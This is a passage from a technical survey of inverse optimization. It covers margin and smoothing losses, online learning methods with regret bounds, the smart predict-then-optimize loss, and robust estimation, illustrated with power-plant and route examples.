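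The update in step 3 is a *mirror descent* step, which replaces the usual squared distance between the old and new $\theta$ with another measure. With an entropy-based measure, it multiplies each cost by $e^{-\eta g_k}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the costs if their sum exceeds a limit. Costs therefore stay positive without any projection. Suppose both plants cost 0.5, the draw is $(6,4)$ and the best alternative is $(2,8)$, so $g=(4,-4)$. A step size of 0.05 multiplies the first cost by 0.82 and the second by 1.22, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about $(0.40,\,0.60)$.

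If the solver stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best alternative, $g$ is still a subgradient up to an error of $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps, the expected gap to the lowest loss is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus the average solver error. A strongly convex penalty improves the rate to $1/T$, with a correspondingly weighted solver error. In a test with 20 yes-or-no decisions and 0.03 seconds per solver call, random sampling, early stopping and multiplicative updates each sped up convergence, and combining all three was fastest.

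The most informative comparison of accuracy used 100 decisions from an expert who solved a problem with ten yes-or-no choices under slightly disturbed costs. On undisturbed test decisions, the augmented loss had smaller errors in parameters, decisions and cost than the plain gap with a normalization, and took 241 seconds compared with 230. The distance loss took 6,192 seconds and was less accurate. All the decisions in these experiments are simulated.

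### A margin on the dual prices

*Maximum Optimality Margin* (Sun, Liu and Li, 2023) adds a margin to the optimality conditions of a linear program instead of comparing the observed decision with its alternatives. At a corner of a linear program, some variables are zero. The *reduced cost* of each of these variables is the rate at which the total cost would rise if that variable were increased, so the corner is optimal if no reduced cost is negative. The method penalizes reduced costs below 1 and adds a penalty on the size of the parameters.

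For the plan $(6,4)$, the zero variables are the surplus over demand and the unused capacity of plant 1. Their reduced costs are $\theta_2$ and $\theta_2-\theta_1$, which are the dual prices $p$ and $q_1$ from the KKT conditions. The KKT conditions only require these prices to be nonnegative, but this method seeks prices clearly above zero.

Fitting requires solving one convex program, with no forward solver or search over alternatives, and setting all costs to zero does not give a perfect fit. However, the observed decision must be a corner of the feasible region, because the method needs to know which variables are zero. This can't be determined from a meter reading of $(6.3,\,3.6)$, so Li and colleagues leave the method out of their tests with noisy decisions. In their problem where $\theta$ multiplies the signal, with noise in the costs rather than the decisions, the method reached zero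 decision error at 300 observations, while the semiparametric and KKT methods never improved.

### Routes across Los Angeles

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on travel times that Uber recorded in 2018 and 2019 between 45 districts of downtown Los Angeles, joined by 93 links. The forward problem is to find the quickest path from the easternmost district to the westernmost. The candidates are linear functions of a signal with 12 components, including wind speed, visibility and time of day, so there are 1,116 unknown parameters. The table shows results on held-out data, averaged over 30 random splits.

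| Method | Decision error | Extra travel time | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young | 1.89 | 0.84% | 11 |
| Maximum optimality margin | 4.64 | 3.26% | 1,218 |
| KKT residual | 7.07 | 12.40% | 281 |
| Semiparametric | 6.78 | 29.28% | 839 |
| First-order | 7.17 | 30.41% | 256 |

The two methods that exclude zero costs perform much better than the others. The first-order result includes runs in which the solver failed and Li and colleagues substituted zero costs, which is equivalent to picking a route at random.

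This is a hard prediction problem with real travel times, but a solver, not a driver, chose each route using those times. Every observed decision is therefore exactly optimal for its hour, and the misfit comes from traffic that the 12 components don't capture.

It is also unclear how much smoothing contributed. The paper's supplement defines the smoothed problem over whole routes, with entries of 0 or 1. Each entry equals its own square, so the quadratic term adds a constant $\lambda/2$ to the cost of each link and smooths nothing. If the solver did search only whole routes, the winning method was the plain gap with a small known constant added to each link's cost, fitted by stochastic gradient descent. The constant would still prevent zero costs from explaining every observed route, since only routes with the fewest links would then be optimal.

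### Both repairs on the same record

To apply the augmented loss to the ten-day record, let $\Delta$ be $m$ times the largest change in either plant's output, so that the two observed plans are $4m$ apart. With nonnegative costs, the wasteful corner $(6,8)$ never determines the maximum, and the average loss is

$$3.6\max(0,\,m-d)+0.4\max(0,\,m+d).$$

The loss falls until $d=m$ and rises afterward. With $m=0.2$ and costs that sum to 1, the estimated costs are $(0.4,\,0.6)$. The next table gives the estimated cost advantage $d$ of plant 1 for other records, with $\lambda=0.1$ for the smoothed fits.

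| Share of days at (6,4) | Plain gap | Smoothed, $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ | Smoothed, centred on (4,6) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 or more | 0.2 or more | 0.4 or more | 0.2 or more |
| 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

With a margin, the estimate depends on which choice is made on most days but not on the size of that majority, so seven days in ten and nine in ten give the same estimate. Its size equals the margin the analyst chose. With smoothing, the estimate does respond to the size of the majority, but its scale depends on $\lambda$ and its zero point on the centre of $\Omega$. If costs are not required to sum to 1, the margin has no effect on the relative costs. A small penalty on the length of $\theta$ then gives $(0,m)$, so the estimated cost of plant 1 is zero whatever the margin is. Maximum optimality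 margin also returns $d=0.2$ for the original record if the required reduced cost is 0.2, costs sum to 1 and the penalty on parameters is negligible.

Neither a margin nor smoothing corrects an operator's mistakes. In the eight-day levy record, where the true $d$ is 2 and the operator errs at a levy of 1, the plain gap gave estimates of $d$ from 1 to 1.5. A margin of 1 gives 1.5, and a margin of 2 gives the same range as the plain gap. Smoothing around $(4,6)$ gives 1.2 to 1.3 with $\lambda=0.05$ and 1 with $\lambda=1$. These losses had little left to fix because the varied levies had already removed the tie.

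### What each assumes about the operator

Smoothing fits best when the operator's average choice shifts gradually as the costs change, at the pace set by $\lambda$, and when an indifferent operator would on average choose the plan that minimizes $\Omega$. Replacing the square with an entropy term over the list of possible decisions gives the logistic choice model. If the pace is wrong, more data doesn't help. Li and colleagues reran the problem with ten free components, adding standard normal noise to the costs as if the decision maker misjudged them each time. The parameter error stayed near 1.7 from 100 to 1,000 observations. Such a decision maker switches between endpoints far more gradually than $\lambda=0.1$ implies, and fitting shrinks each parameter from its true value of 0.5 to about 0.33 to account for the extra switching.

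Using a margin assumes that the chosen decision was clearly better than the alternatives, and by a larger amount for alternatives that differed more from it. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues need a condition of this kind to prove that every optimal decision can have zero loss, and they call it a strong assumption that fails in general. It fails for an operator with true costs of 0.49 and 0.51 who runs $(6,4)$ every day. The true advantage is 0.02, so with $m=0.2$ the true costs have a loss of 0.72, while costs of 0.1 and 0.9 have none. The estimated costs still predict the right plan, but they overstate how strongly the operator prefers it.

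Learning can be fast when the best decision always beats the others by some fixed margin in value. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) studies a learner who sees one decision at a time and updates the objective after each, and treats this as minimizing a sequence of Fenchel-Young losses. With such a margin, the total of the learner's suboptimality losses and the losses from the decisions it recommends stays below a fixed bound, however long the sequence runs.

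## From a small loss to good decisions

Suppose a decision maker has two options, A and B, with true costs of 1 and 10, and picks A. A learner who sees only that choice estimates the costs as 1.01 for A and 1.00 for B. Under this estimate, the suboptimality gap of the observed choice is 0.01. But anyone who acts on the estimate picks B, which has a true cost of 10 instead of 1, so the true regret is 9.

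Rescaling the costs doesn't remove the mismatch. If each pair of costs is scaled to sum to 1, the gap is 0.005 and the regret is 0.82. The gap can also be large when the regret is small, so neither quantity bounds the other. If the true costs are 1 and 1.01 and the learned ones are 10 and 1, the gap is 9 and the regret is 0.01.

### When the loss on one decision limits the regret

Some of the other losses do limit the regret. Suppose the true costs are linear and the observed decision $\hat x$ is exactly optimal under them. The regret is then $\theta^*\cdot(x^\theta-\hat x)$, which is at most the length of $\theta^*$ times the distance between the two decisions. The regret is therefore small when the predicted decision is close to the observed one. Any loss that bounds this distance also limits the regret, such as the augmented suboptimality loss or, apart from its smoothing term, the Fenchel-Young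 loss. If we write A as $(1,0)$ and B as $(0,1)$ and use straight-line distance as the margin, the augmented loss in the example is $0.01+1.41=1.42$, which clearly indicates a poor fit.

A small gap guarantees a small regret if the learned cost has curvature of at least $\gamma>0$, because the gap then also limits the distance. If the true cost rises by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the regret is at most $G\sqrt{2\,\text{gap}/\gamma}$. For the cost $\tfrac12x^2-\theta x$ without constraints, the gap and the regret both equal $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. For linear costs, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound is useless, so any guarantee has to come from many decisions together.

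### The gap and the regret add up

For linear costs, an identity connects the two quantities:

$$(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot(\hat x-x^\theta)=\underbrace{\theta\cdot\hat x-\theta\cdot x^\theta}_{\text{gap under }\theta}+\underbrace{\theta^*\cdot x^\theta-\theta^*\cdot\hat x}_{\text{true regret}}.$$

Multiplying out the left side and regrouping the four terms verifies the identity. Neither the gap nor the regret can be negative, because $x^\theta$ is optimal under $\theta$ and $\hat x$ is optimal under $\theta^*$. In the A/B example, the left side is $(0.01,\,-9)\cdot(1,\,-1)=9.01$, which is a gap of 0.01 plus a regret of 9. If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, the same identity holds with features in place of decisions.

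A learner cannot compute the left side, because it contains $\theta^*$. But it can compute the second factor, the observed decision minus the predicted one, which is also the subgradient of the gap. A step in the opposite direction reduces the distance to $\theta^*$ by an amount that depends on the gap and the regret together.

### Bounding the regret without seeing the costs

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider turned this into a learning method in 2017, and Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, extended it. Learning proceeds in rounds. In round $t$, the learner sees the signal and the feasible set, and recommends the decision $x_t$ that is optimal under the current estimate $\theta_t$. Then the learner sees what the expert chose, $\hat x_t$, and updates the estimate with $g_t=\hat x_t-x_t$:

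$$\theta_{t+1}=\text{the candidate nearest to }\ \theta_t-\eta\,g_t .$$

If the candidates form a convex set that contains $\theta^*$, moving to the nearest candidate cannot increase the distance to $\theta^*$. Expanding the square and applying the identity gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,(\text{gap}_t+\text{regret}_t)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

In the A/B example, a step size of 0.05 moves the estimate from $(1.01,\,1.00)$ to $(0.96,\,1.05)$, which already ranks the options correctly. The squared distance to the true costs falls from 81.0 to 80.1. The update doesn't use the fact that the mistake added 9 to the true cost, but the squared distance falls by this much because the mistake was so large. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the learner can make only a limited number of large mistakes.

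Now add up the inequality over $T$ rounds. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two candidates and $K$ the largest distance between two decisions in the same feasible set. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T(\text{gap}_t+\text{regret}_t)\ \le\ \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,TK^2}{2}=DK\sqrt T\quad\text{for }\ \eta=\frac{D}{K\sqrt T}.$$

Both terms on the left are nonnegative, so the total true regret is also at most $DK\sqrt T$. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, even though the learner never observes the value of any decision. Bärmann and colleagues also analyze multiplicative updates for nonnegative costs that sum to 1. With $n$ costs, the average error of these updates is at most $2K\sqrt{\ln n/T}$, where $K$ is now the largest change in any one component.

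The result needs no assumption about how signals arise, and even an adversary may choose them. The feasible sets can be discrete, as long as the learner knows them and can minimize any linear cost over them. The true objective, however, has to be linear in known features and stay fixed, and the expert has to choose optimally. (If the expert makes mistakes, the bound compares the learner with what the expert did instead of with the best decision.)

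In a simulation by Bärmann and colleagues, a customer chose among 1,000 goods subject to a budget, and the true utilities summed to 1. With multiplicative updates, the average of gap plus regret was 0.20 after 10 rounds, 0.03 after 100 and below 0.01 after 1,000. The learner eventually made nearly optimal choices for the customer, even though its estimated utilities never converged to the true ones and the sum of their absolute errors levelled off at about 0.1.

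Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, define regret differently, as the total distance loss minus that of the best fixed $\theta$. After each noisy decision, they update the estimate by minimizing that decision's distance loss plus a penalty for moving away from the previous estimate. They prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for strongly convex costs under some further conditions. This bound applies to predicting decisions, not to the cost of acting on the estimate.

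### Fitting every past decision is not enough

A more obvious strategy, known as follow-the-leader, is to refit in every round by choosing the $\theta$ with the smallest total gap over the observations so far. Bärmann and colleagues note that its average regret need not go to zero if an adversary picks the signals.

The two power plants show how it fails. Plant 1's true cost advantage before the levy is 2 per unit, but the analyst knows only that it lies between 0 and 3. On day $k$, the levy on plant 1 is $0.01k$. Suppose the analyst always uses the smallest advantage that fits all past days perfectly. On day 1 that is 0, so at a levy of 0.01 the analyst recommends $(2,8)$. The operator runs $(6,4)$, which is cheaper by $4\times1.99=7.96$. The analyst now knows that the advantage is at least 0.01, uses that value, and makes the same mistake on day 2, when the levy is 0.02.

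After 100 days, the total regret is 598. Each estimate fits all earlier days with a gap of zero, and the gaps on the new days add up to only 4. If the levy rises by $1/T$ a day over $T$ days, the total regret is about $6T$, so it grows in proportion to the number of days.

Gradient steps avoid this trap because they move the estimate further than needed to fit the data. With a step size of 0.05, each mistake raises the estimated advantage by 0.2, and the analyst errs on only five of the 100 days (if ties go to plant 1), with a total regret of 31.8. But with steps of this size, the estimate never settles. If it alternates between 1.9 and 2.1, an adversary who sets the levy just short of it each time can make the analyst lose almost 0.4 a day indefinitely. The step size therefore has to shrink as the horizon grows, which is why the bound is of order $\sqrt T$.

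When only one number is unknown, the analyst can do better by always using the midpoint of the range that fits the observed decisions. A mistake then rules out at least half the range, and both the levy and the true advantage lie in the half that remains. The first mistake costs at most 6, the second at most 3, and so on, so the total never exceeds 12.

These failures occur only when the signals arrive in an unfavourable sequence. In another simulation by Bärmann and colleagues, with 50 divisible goods and random prices and budgets, refitting in every round also brought the regret close to zero, although large early errors delayed this.

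### Choosing θ for the worst case

Finding the right "middle" is harder with more than one unknown number. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) start with a fixed record of optimal decisions and ask which $\theta$ minimizes regret on the worst new problem. They measure error by the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the regret is at most the sine of the angle times the length of $\theta^*$ times the diameter of the feasible set, and some problem reaches this limit. In the A/B example, the angle is 39.6 degrees and the limit is 9.05, so the actual regret of 9 is almost the worst that an error of that size can cause.

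The best choice is therefore the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any objective that fits the record. For the 45-degree wedge of costs consistent with the plan $(6,4)$, the circumcenter is also the incenter, and its worst-case regret is 0.38 times the product of the length of $\theta^*$ and the diameter. Choosing equal costs, which lie on the edge of the wedge, raises the worst-case regret to 0.71 times that product.

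Besbes and colleagues prove that total regret can grow in proportion to $T$ when the learner recomputes the circumcenter after every observation, which seems the natural way to learn online. This happens because the circumcenter can lie on the boundary of the set of objectives that fit the observations, just as the centre of the smallest circle around a right triangle lies at the midpoint of the longest side. An adversary can then offer two options that the current estimate ranks wrongly by a tiny margin, while the true objective separates them clearly. The learner incurs regret for the mistake, but the expert's choice rules out only a thin slice of the set.

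They fix this by replacing the set with a slightly larger cone that has an elliptical cross-section. The cone's axis is always well inside it, so a mistake with high regret cuts off a substantial part of the cone. When a decision is nearly optimal, the method skips the update to keep the cone from becoming too thin. The total regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $d^4\ln T$ for $d$ unknown costs, the first bound for this problem that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The bound holds for arbitrary feasible sets of bounded diameter, but only if the expert's decisions are always exactly optimal.

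### From logarithmic regret to a fixed total

The bound of order $\sqrt T$ doesn't use everything that exact data provide. Write $r_t$ for the gap plus the regret in round $t$. With an optimal expert, $r_t$ is never negative, and it is at most some constant $B$, so $r_t^2\le B\,r_t$. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, combine this fact with the online Newton step, a standard algorithm that takes shorter steps in directions it has already seen often. For a small enough $\eta$, it guarantees

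$$\sum_t r_t\ \le\ \frac{C\,d\ln T}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t r_t^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Setting $\eta=1/(5B)$ makes the last term at most a fifth of the left side, and moving it across leaves a total of order $d\ln T$. Gollapudi and colleagues had reached the same order in 2021, but their method keeps track of every past constraint and so slows down as the record grows. The method of Sakaue and colleagues needs the same amount of work in every round.

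They also prove a lower limit, by a simple argument. Let every cost be $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, each decided by a coin toss. In round $i$, the only choice is whether to move one unit forward or backward along component $i$. Earlier rounds have revealed nothing about that cost, so any learner is wrong half the time, and each mistake costs $2/\sqrt d$. After $d$ rounds the expected regret is $\sqrt d$. (Sakaue and colleagues state the limit as order $d$, because they let the decisions get larger as $d$ grows.)

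Sakaue and Bao assume a clear margin in value, and it remained open whether the total could stay below a fixed polynomial in $d$ over any number of rounds without that assumption. In 2026, Dewasurendra proved a bound of order $d$ for arbitrary feasible sets, using a method whose computation per round grows like $T$ to a power proportional to $d$.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, soon achieved the same order with a fast and simple rule. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the proof from a single prompt, and the human researchers then verified it and extended its applications. The rule keeps a matrix $H$, initially the identity, that records which directions the learner has already explored. With $g_t$ now scaled to length 1, each mistake triggers the updates

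$$s_t=\sqrt{g_t\cdot H_t^{-1}g_t},\qquad H_{t+1}=H_t+\frac{\tau}{s_t}\,g_tg_t^\top,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha H_{t+1}^{-1}g_t,$$

where $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are constants. As in the gradient method, a large error brings the estimate closer to $\theta^*$, at a price proportional to $s_t^2$. The sum of these prices has to stay bounded. To prove that it does, Cai and colleagues track the trace of $H_t^{-1/2}$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. It starts at $d$, falls by at least $\tau s_t^2/4$ with each mistake and never goes below zero, so the prices add up to at most $4d/\tau$ however long the learning lasts. Earlier proofs tracked the logarithm of the determinant of $H_t$, which keeps growing, and that is where their factor of $\ln T$ came from. If $\theta^*$ and all decisions lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, the total regret stays below $21d$.

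*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the order of the regret bound to $\sqrt d$, which matches the lower bound. Its randomized method compares the available decisions in pairs and uses a linear program to decide how often to recommend each one, without committing to an objective. The result settled the theoretical question but is of little practical use, because the constant is $2^{21}$, about two million, and the computation has no polynomial bound. Each round adds at most 2 to the regret on this scale, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first million rounds.

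*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) removed both drawbacks. In the rule of Cai and colleagues, every update to $H$ is permanent, so each one has to be small, which increases the regret by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Gupta and colleagues make larger updates and cancel each one once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was at the time of the update. Their rule is deterministic, works with an explicit estimate of $\theta^*$, and keeps the total regret below $13\sqrt d$ for any number of rounds. With 100 unknown costs, this bound is 130, compared with about 2,080 for the rule of Cai and colleagues and a lower limit of 10.

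The table gives the order of the total regret after $T$ rounds when $\theta^*$ and all decisions lie within distance 1 of the origin.

| Method | Total regret | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | $\sqrt T$ | one forward solve and order $d$ arithmetic |
| Besbes and colleagues | $d^4\ln T$ | polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
| Sakaue and colleagues | $d\ln T$ | one forward solve, order $d^2$ arithmetic and a projection |
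| Cai and colleagues | $d$ | one forward solve and order $d^2$ arithmetic |
| Sakaue | $\sqrt d$ in expectation | no polynomial bound |
| Gupta and colleagues | $\sqrt d$ | one forward solve and order $d^2\ln T$ arithmetic on average |
| Lower limit for any learner | $\sqrt d$ | |

All these upper bounds assume a fixed linear objective and known feasible sets. The bounds for the rules of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues hold even if the expert is suboptimal, as long as the expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation in every round by the true objective. The regret then measures how much worse the learner's recommendations are than the expert's choices.

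A bound on the total regret can also limit the number of mistakes. Bärmann and colleagues observe that if every wrong decision adds at least some amount $\Delta$ to the regret, the number of wrong decisions is at most the total regret divided by $\Delta$. With 10 unknown costs and $\Delta=0.1$, the bound of Gupta and colleagues allows at most 411 wrong decisions, however long the learner continues. Without such a $\Delta$, a learner could keep making mistakes forever if the regret from each one shrank fast enough.

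### Picking one objective to use

The online bounds cover a sequence of estimates, but an analyst often wants a single estimate to use once learning stops. The usual approach is to average the sequence. If the signals are independent draws from one source, Bärmann and colleagues prove that the expected gap of the averaged objective shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This guarantee relies on the gap being convex in $\theta$, so it does not cover the true regret, which is not convex.

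In the A/B problem, suppose nine estimates put the costs at $(1,\,1.5)$ and one puts them at $(10,\,1)$. Nine of the ten lead to the correct choice, so their average regret is 0.9. The averaged costs are $(1.9,\,1.45)$, which favour B and give a regret of 9. Something similar may have happened in the simulation with 1,000 goods. When Bärmann and colleagues stopped the updates after 100 rounds, the latest estimate continued to produce decisions almost as good as those from the true objective, while the average of all 100 estimates produced much worse ones.

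Picking one of the $T$ estimates at random does have a guarantee. The learner computed $\theta_t$ before seeing signal $t$, so the expected regret of $\theta_t$ in round $t$ equals its expected regret on a new signal from the same source. The expected regret of the random pick is therefore the expected total regret divided by $T$. With the rule of Gupta and colleagues, this is at most $13\sqrt d/T$, or about 0.04 for 10 unknown costs and 1,000 rounds. An analyst with a fixed record of exact decisions can get the same guarantee by going through the record once, one decision at a time.

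### What the d/T bound covers

An analyst with a fixed record can also fit all of it at once. The guarantee of order $d/T$ that Fatemi and colleagues prove for exact data applies to this case, but it bounds neither the gap nor the regret. It bounds the probability that, for a new signal, the expert's decision is not among the optimal decisions under the learned objective. The learned objective must fit all $T$ decisions with a gap of exactly zero, and the signals must be independent draws from the same source as the new one. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the record, the chance of such a mismatch is then at most

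$$\frac2T\Big(d+\ln\frac1\beta\Big),$$

provided $T$ is more than twice the expression in brackets. With 10 parameters, 1,000 observations and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 2.6%.

In the proof, each observed decision is a random constraint on $\theta$, and a mismatch on a new signal means that the learned $\theta$ violates a new constraint from the same source. A known theorem about random convex programs shows that such violations are rare when the record is long compared with the number of parameters. This argument doesn't use the size of the gap. The estimate of 1.01 and 1.00 in the A/B example violates its only constraint, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though the violation is only 0.01.

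A candidate objective can have a mismatch probability of zero and still lead to bad decisions if it allows ties. Fatemi and colleagues give an example in which a decision has two components, each between $-1$ and 1. The true cost is $-a_1+a_2$ on half of the days and $-a_1-a_2$ on the others. The expert always sets $a_1=1$, and sets $a_2$ to $-1$ or 1 depending on the day. The expert's decision is always optimal under the candidate cost $-a_1$, so the mismatch probability is zero. But this candidate doesn't depend on $a_2$, so all values of $a_2$ are tied. If the learner always picks the opposite extreme from the expert, its true cost is 2 higher than the expert's every day.

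The incenter removes this problem by keeping a margin between the observed decision and every alternative. Fatemi and colleagues prove that if the inverse-feasible set of the record has an interior, the same bound limits the probability that the learner's decision differs from the expert's. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the incenter always had the lowest mismatch rate, and every tested method's rate fell roughly like $1/T$.

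This version of the bound does give a bound on regret. If the regret of a wrong decision is never more than $M$, the expected regret on a new signal is at most $M$ times the mismatch probability. With $M=9$ and a mismatch probability of 2.6%, that is 0.23. The analyst has to get $M$ from outside knowledge about the scale of the true objective, because it can't be inferred from the decisions alone.

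A learner may often miss the best decision but incur little regret when another decision is almost as good. The regret of order $\sqrt d/T$ for a randomly picked online estimate is therefore consistent with $d/T$ being the best possible order for mismatches.

Fatemi and colleagues also construct a problem for methods that fit the whole record perfectly and then pick an extreme point of the set of objectives that fit. Here every mistake adds substantial regret, and these methods have expected total regret of at least $d\ln\frac{T+1}{d+1}$, even though the signals are random. The researchers conclude that random signals are effectively no easier than adversarial ones for such methods. Gupta and colleagues' later rule would keep total regret below a fixed limit on the same problem, so the logarithmic growth comes from choosing extreme estimates, not from the data.

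### When the true costs come to light

In some applications, the costs become known after the decision. A delivery company chooses a route in the morning using predicted travel times, and by the evening it has a record of the actual times on every road. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) call learning from such data "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO). A training example consists of a signal and the revealed cost vector $c$, and the learner predicts a cost vector $\hat c$ from the signal. The *SPO loss* is the true regret of acting on the prediction:

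$$\ell^{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c\cdot x^{\hat c}-\min_{x\in X}c\cdot x,$$

where $x^{\hat c}$ is optimal under $\hat c$, or the worst such decision under $c$ if several tie. For the prediction of 1.01 and 1.00 in the A/B example, the SPO loss is 9, while the suboptimality gap is 0.01.

The SPO loss jumps whenever the prediction switches decisions, just like the distance loss, so Elmachtoub and Grigas also propose a convex substitute called SPO+. If $\hat x$ is the best decision under the revealed costs, we can write it as

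$$\ell^{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{x\in X}\big[\,2\hat c\cdot(\hat x-x)+c\cdot(x-\hat x)\,\big].$$

This is the augmented suboptimality loss at $2\hat c$, with the true extra cost of each alternative as its margin. The loss is never below the regret, because at $x=x^{\hat c}$ the first term in the maximum is nonnegative and the second is the regret. In the A/B example, the loss is 9.02. In inverse optimization, the analyst doesn't know the true costs needed to compute $c\cdot(x-\hat x)$, and so can use the same formula only with an invented margin, such as the number of streets on which two routes differ. Sakaue and Bao, and Fatemi and colleagues, both identify this as the difference between the two problems.

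Anyone with SPO data can turn it into inverse-optimization data by solving for the best decision and discarding the costs, but not the other way around. Li and colleagues did this in their Los Angeles experiment. They could report the extra travel time of each learned objective because Uber's records contained the travel times, which were withheld from the learning methods.

Fatemi and colleagues compare their rate of $d/T$ with the $1/\sqrt T$ rate that El Balghiti and colleagues proved for the SPO loss, which is slower even though SPO learners have more data. But the SPO result holds even when costs vary randomly for the same signal and no candidate predicts them exactly, whereas the faster rate applies only when one candidate explains every decision perfectly.

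The revealed costs also let an analyst test a model. With SPO, the analyst can hold out some days, make decisions from the predictions and calculate how much money or time those decisions lost. In inverse optimization, a prediction that matches an optimal expert's held-out decision has zero regret, but the analyst can't tell whether a mismatch has a regret near zero or as large as $M$.

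## Imperfect decision makers and wrong models

If an expert always chooses optimally, the same objective can be used to predict the expert's next decision, describe what the expert wants, and find the best decision. With an imperfect expert, these three tasks can require different objectives.

Suppose the operator of the two power plants runs $(6,5)$ every day, one unit more than the demand of 10, and plant 1 is in fact cheaper. A trader forecasting tomorrow's output should predict $(6,5)$. A regulator who wants to know the costs should conclude that plant 1 is cheaper. A consultant should recommend $(6,4)$. Minimizing the suboptimality gap or the distance loss helps none of them, because if the costs sum to 1, both losses are smallest at $\theta_1=\theta_2$, which doesn't show which plant is cheaper.

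The same log could also come from an operator who keeps one unit in reserve in case a plant fails. Then the operator has made no mistake, the analyst's model leaves out the reserve, and $(6,4)$ is bad advice.

The right loss therefore depends on the task. Forecasting needs a loss that treats the decision maker's usual mistakes as part of the behaviour to predict. To recover the decision maker's costs, the analyst has to assume something about how the mistakes arise. If the goal is to give advice, the loss should not reward a candidate objective for reproducing the mistakes.

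### Tolerating small mistakes

For a decision maker who settles for anything within $\delta$ of the lowest cost, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues propose the *bounded rationality loss*:

$$\ell^{\delta}_\theta(\hat x,u)=\max\{\ell_\theta(\hat x,u)-\delta,\;0\},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the suboptimality gap. Gaps up to $\delta$ count as zero. If the decision maker's true losses never exceed $\delta$, the true objective $\theta^*$ always fits perfectly, so their mistakes can't rule it out.

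In the eight-day levy record, plant 1 has a true cost advantage of $d=2$ before the levy, and the operator wrongly runs $(2,8)$ at a levy of 1. That mistake costs 4. With $\delta=4$, every $d$ from 0.5 to 2 has zero loss. This range is wider than the 1 to 1.5 that minimizes the plain gap, but it includes the true value.

An analyst rarely knows $\delta$, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also estimate it together with $\theta$, by finding the smallest $\delta$ for which some candidate explains every decision. This minimizes the largest gap in the record, which is a convex problem when the cost is linear in $\theta$. For the levy record it gives $d=1.25$ and $\delta=1$. The true loss was four times as large, because the method chooses the objective under which the operator looks most rational. They recommend joint estimation only when the data contain no measurement noise and the model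 is right, because one badly recorded day could determine both estimates.

As with the plain gap, the candidates need a normalization, because halving $\theta$ would also halve the estimated $\delta$.

### Guarding against an unrepresentative record

A fit to ten decisions can be a poor guide to the eleventh. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues respond by minimizing the expected loss under the worst distribution of signals and decisions that lies close to the record. They measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*: the smallest average distance over which the data points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the record form a Wasserstein ball, and the estimate solves

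$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{Q\,:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[\ell_\theta(x,u)\big],$$

where $\hat P_N$ gives each of the $N$ observations equal weight and $Q$ may contain only allowed decisions. If the recorded decisions are all allowed, setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives back the ordinary average loss. The analyst can also replace the expected loss with the average of the worst 10% of losses, say.

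The effect resembles adding a penalty to the average gap. Suppose moving an observation by one unit raises its gap by at most $L(\theta)$. The observations move by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so the worst-case loss is at most the average gap plus $\varepsilon L(\theta)$. For linear costs, $L(\theta)$ is large when the costs are large or when the lowest achievable cost changes sharply with the signal. The method therefore avoids objectives that fit well only if the data are exactly right.

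However, it does not break ties. For example, if costs sum to 1 and distance is the largest change in either plant's output, equal costs remain the best fit, for every radius, to the record of nine plans $(6,4)$ and one plan $(2,8)$ under a fixed signal.

If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, the minimized worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss for new data, with the same confidence. But the radius that guarantees this shrinks very slowly as the number of observations $N$ grows. With ten signal components and ten decision components, it shrinks like $N^{-1/20}$, so halving it takes about a million times as many observations. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead choose the radius $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation in their experiments.

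The problem has an exact convex form if the cost is linear and the signal affects only the constraints. If the signal enters the cost, as a levy does, even computing the worst case for one candidate is NP-hard in general. In that case, the method minimizes a convex upper bound.

### How well the robust method predicted

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compared their method with the first-order method and, on small problems, with the distance loss. They did not test the KKT method. In the first experiment, the costs were linear, and each of the ten training decisions was drawn at random from the decisions whose cost was within 1 of the lowest. The test decisions were exactly optimal. With linear costs, the first-order method is the same as minimizing the plain gap, so comparing it with their method isolates the effect of the Wasserstein ball.

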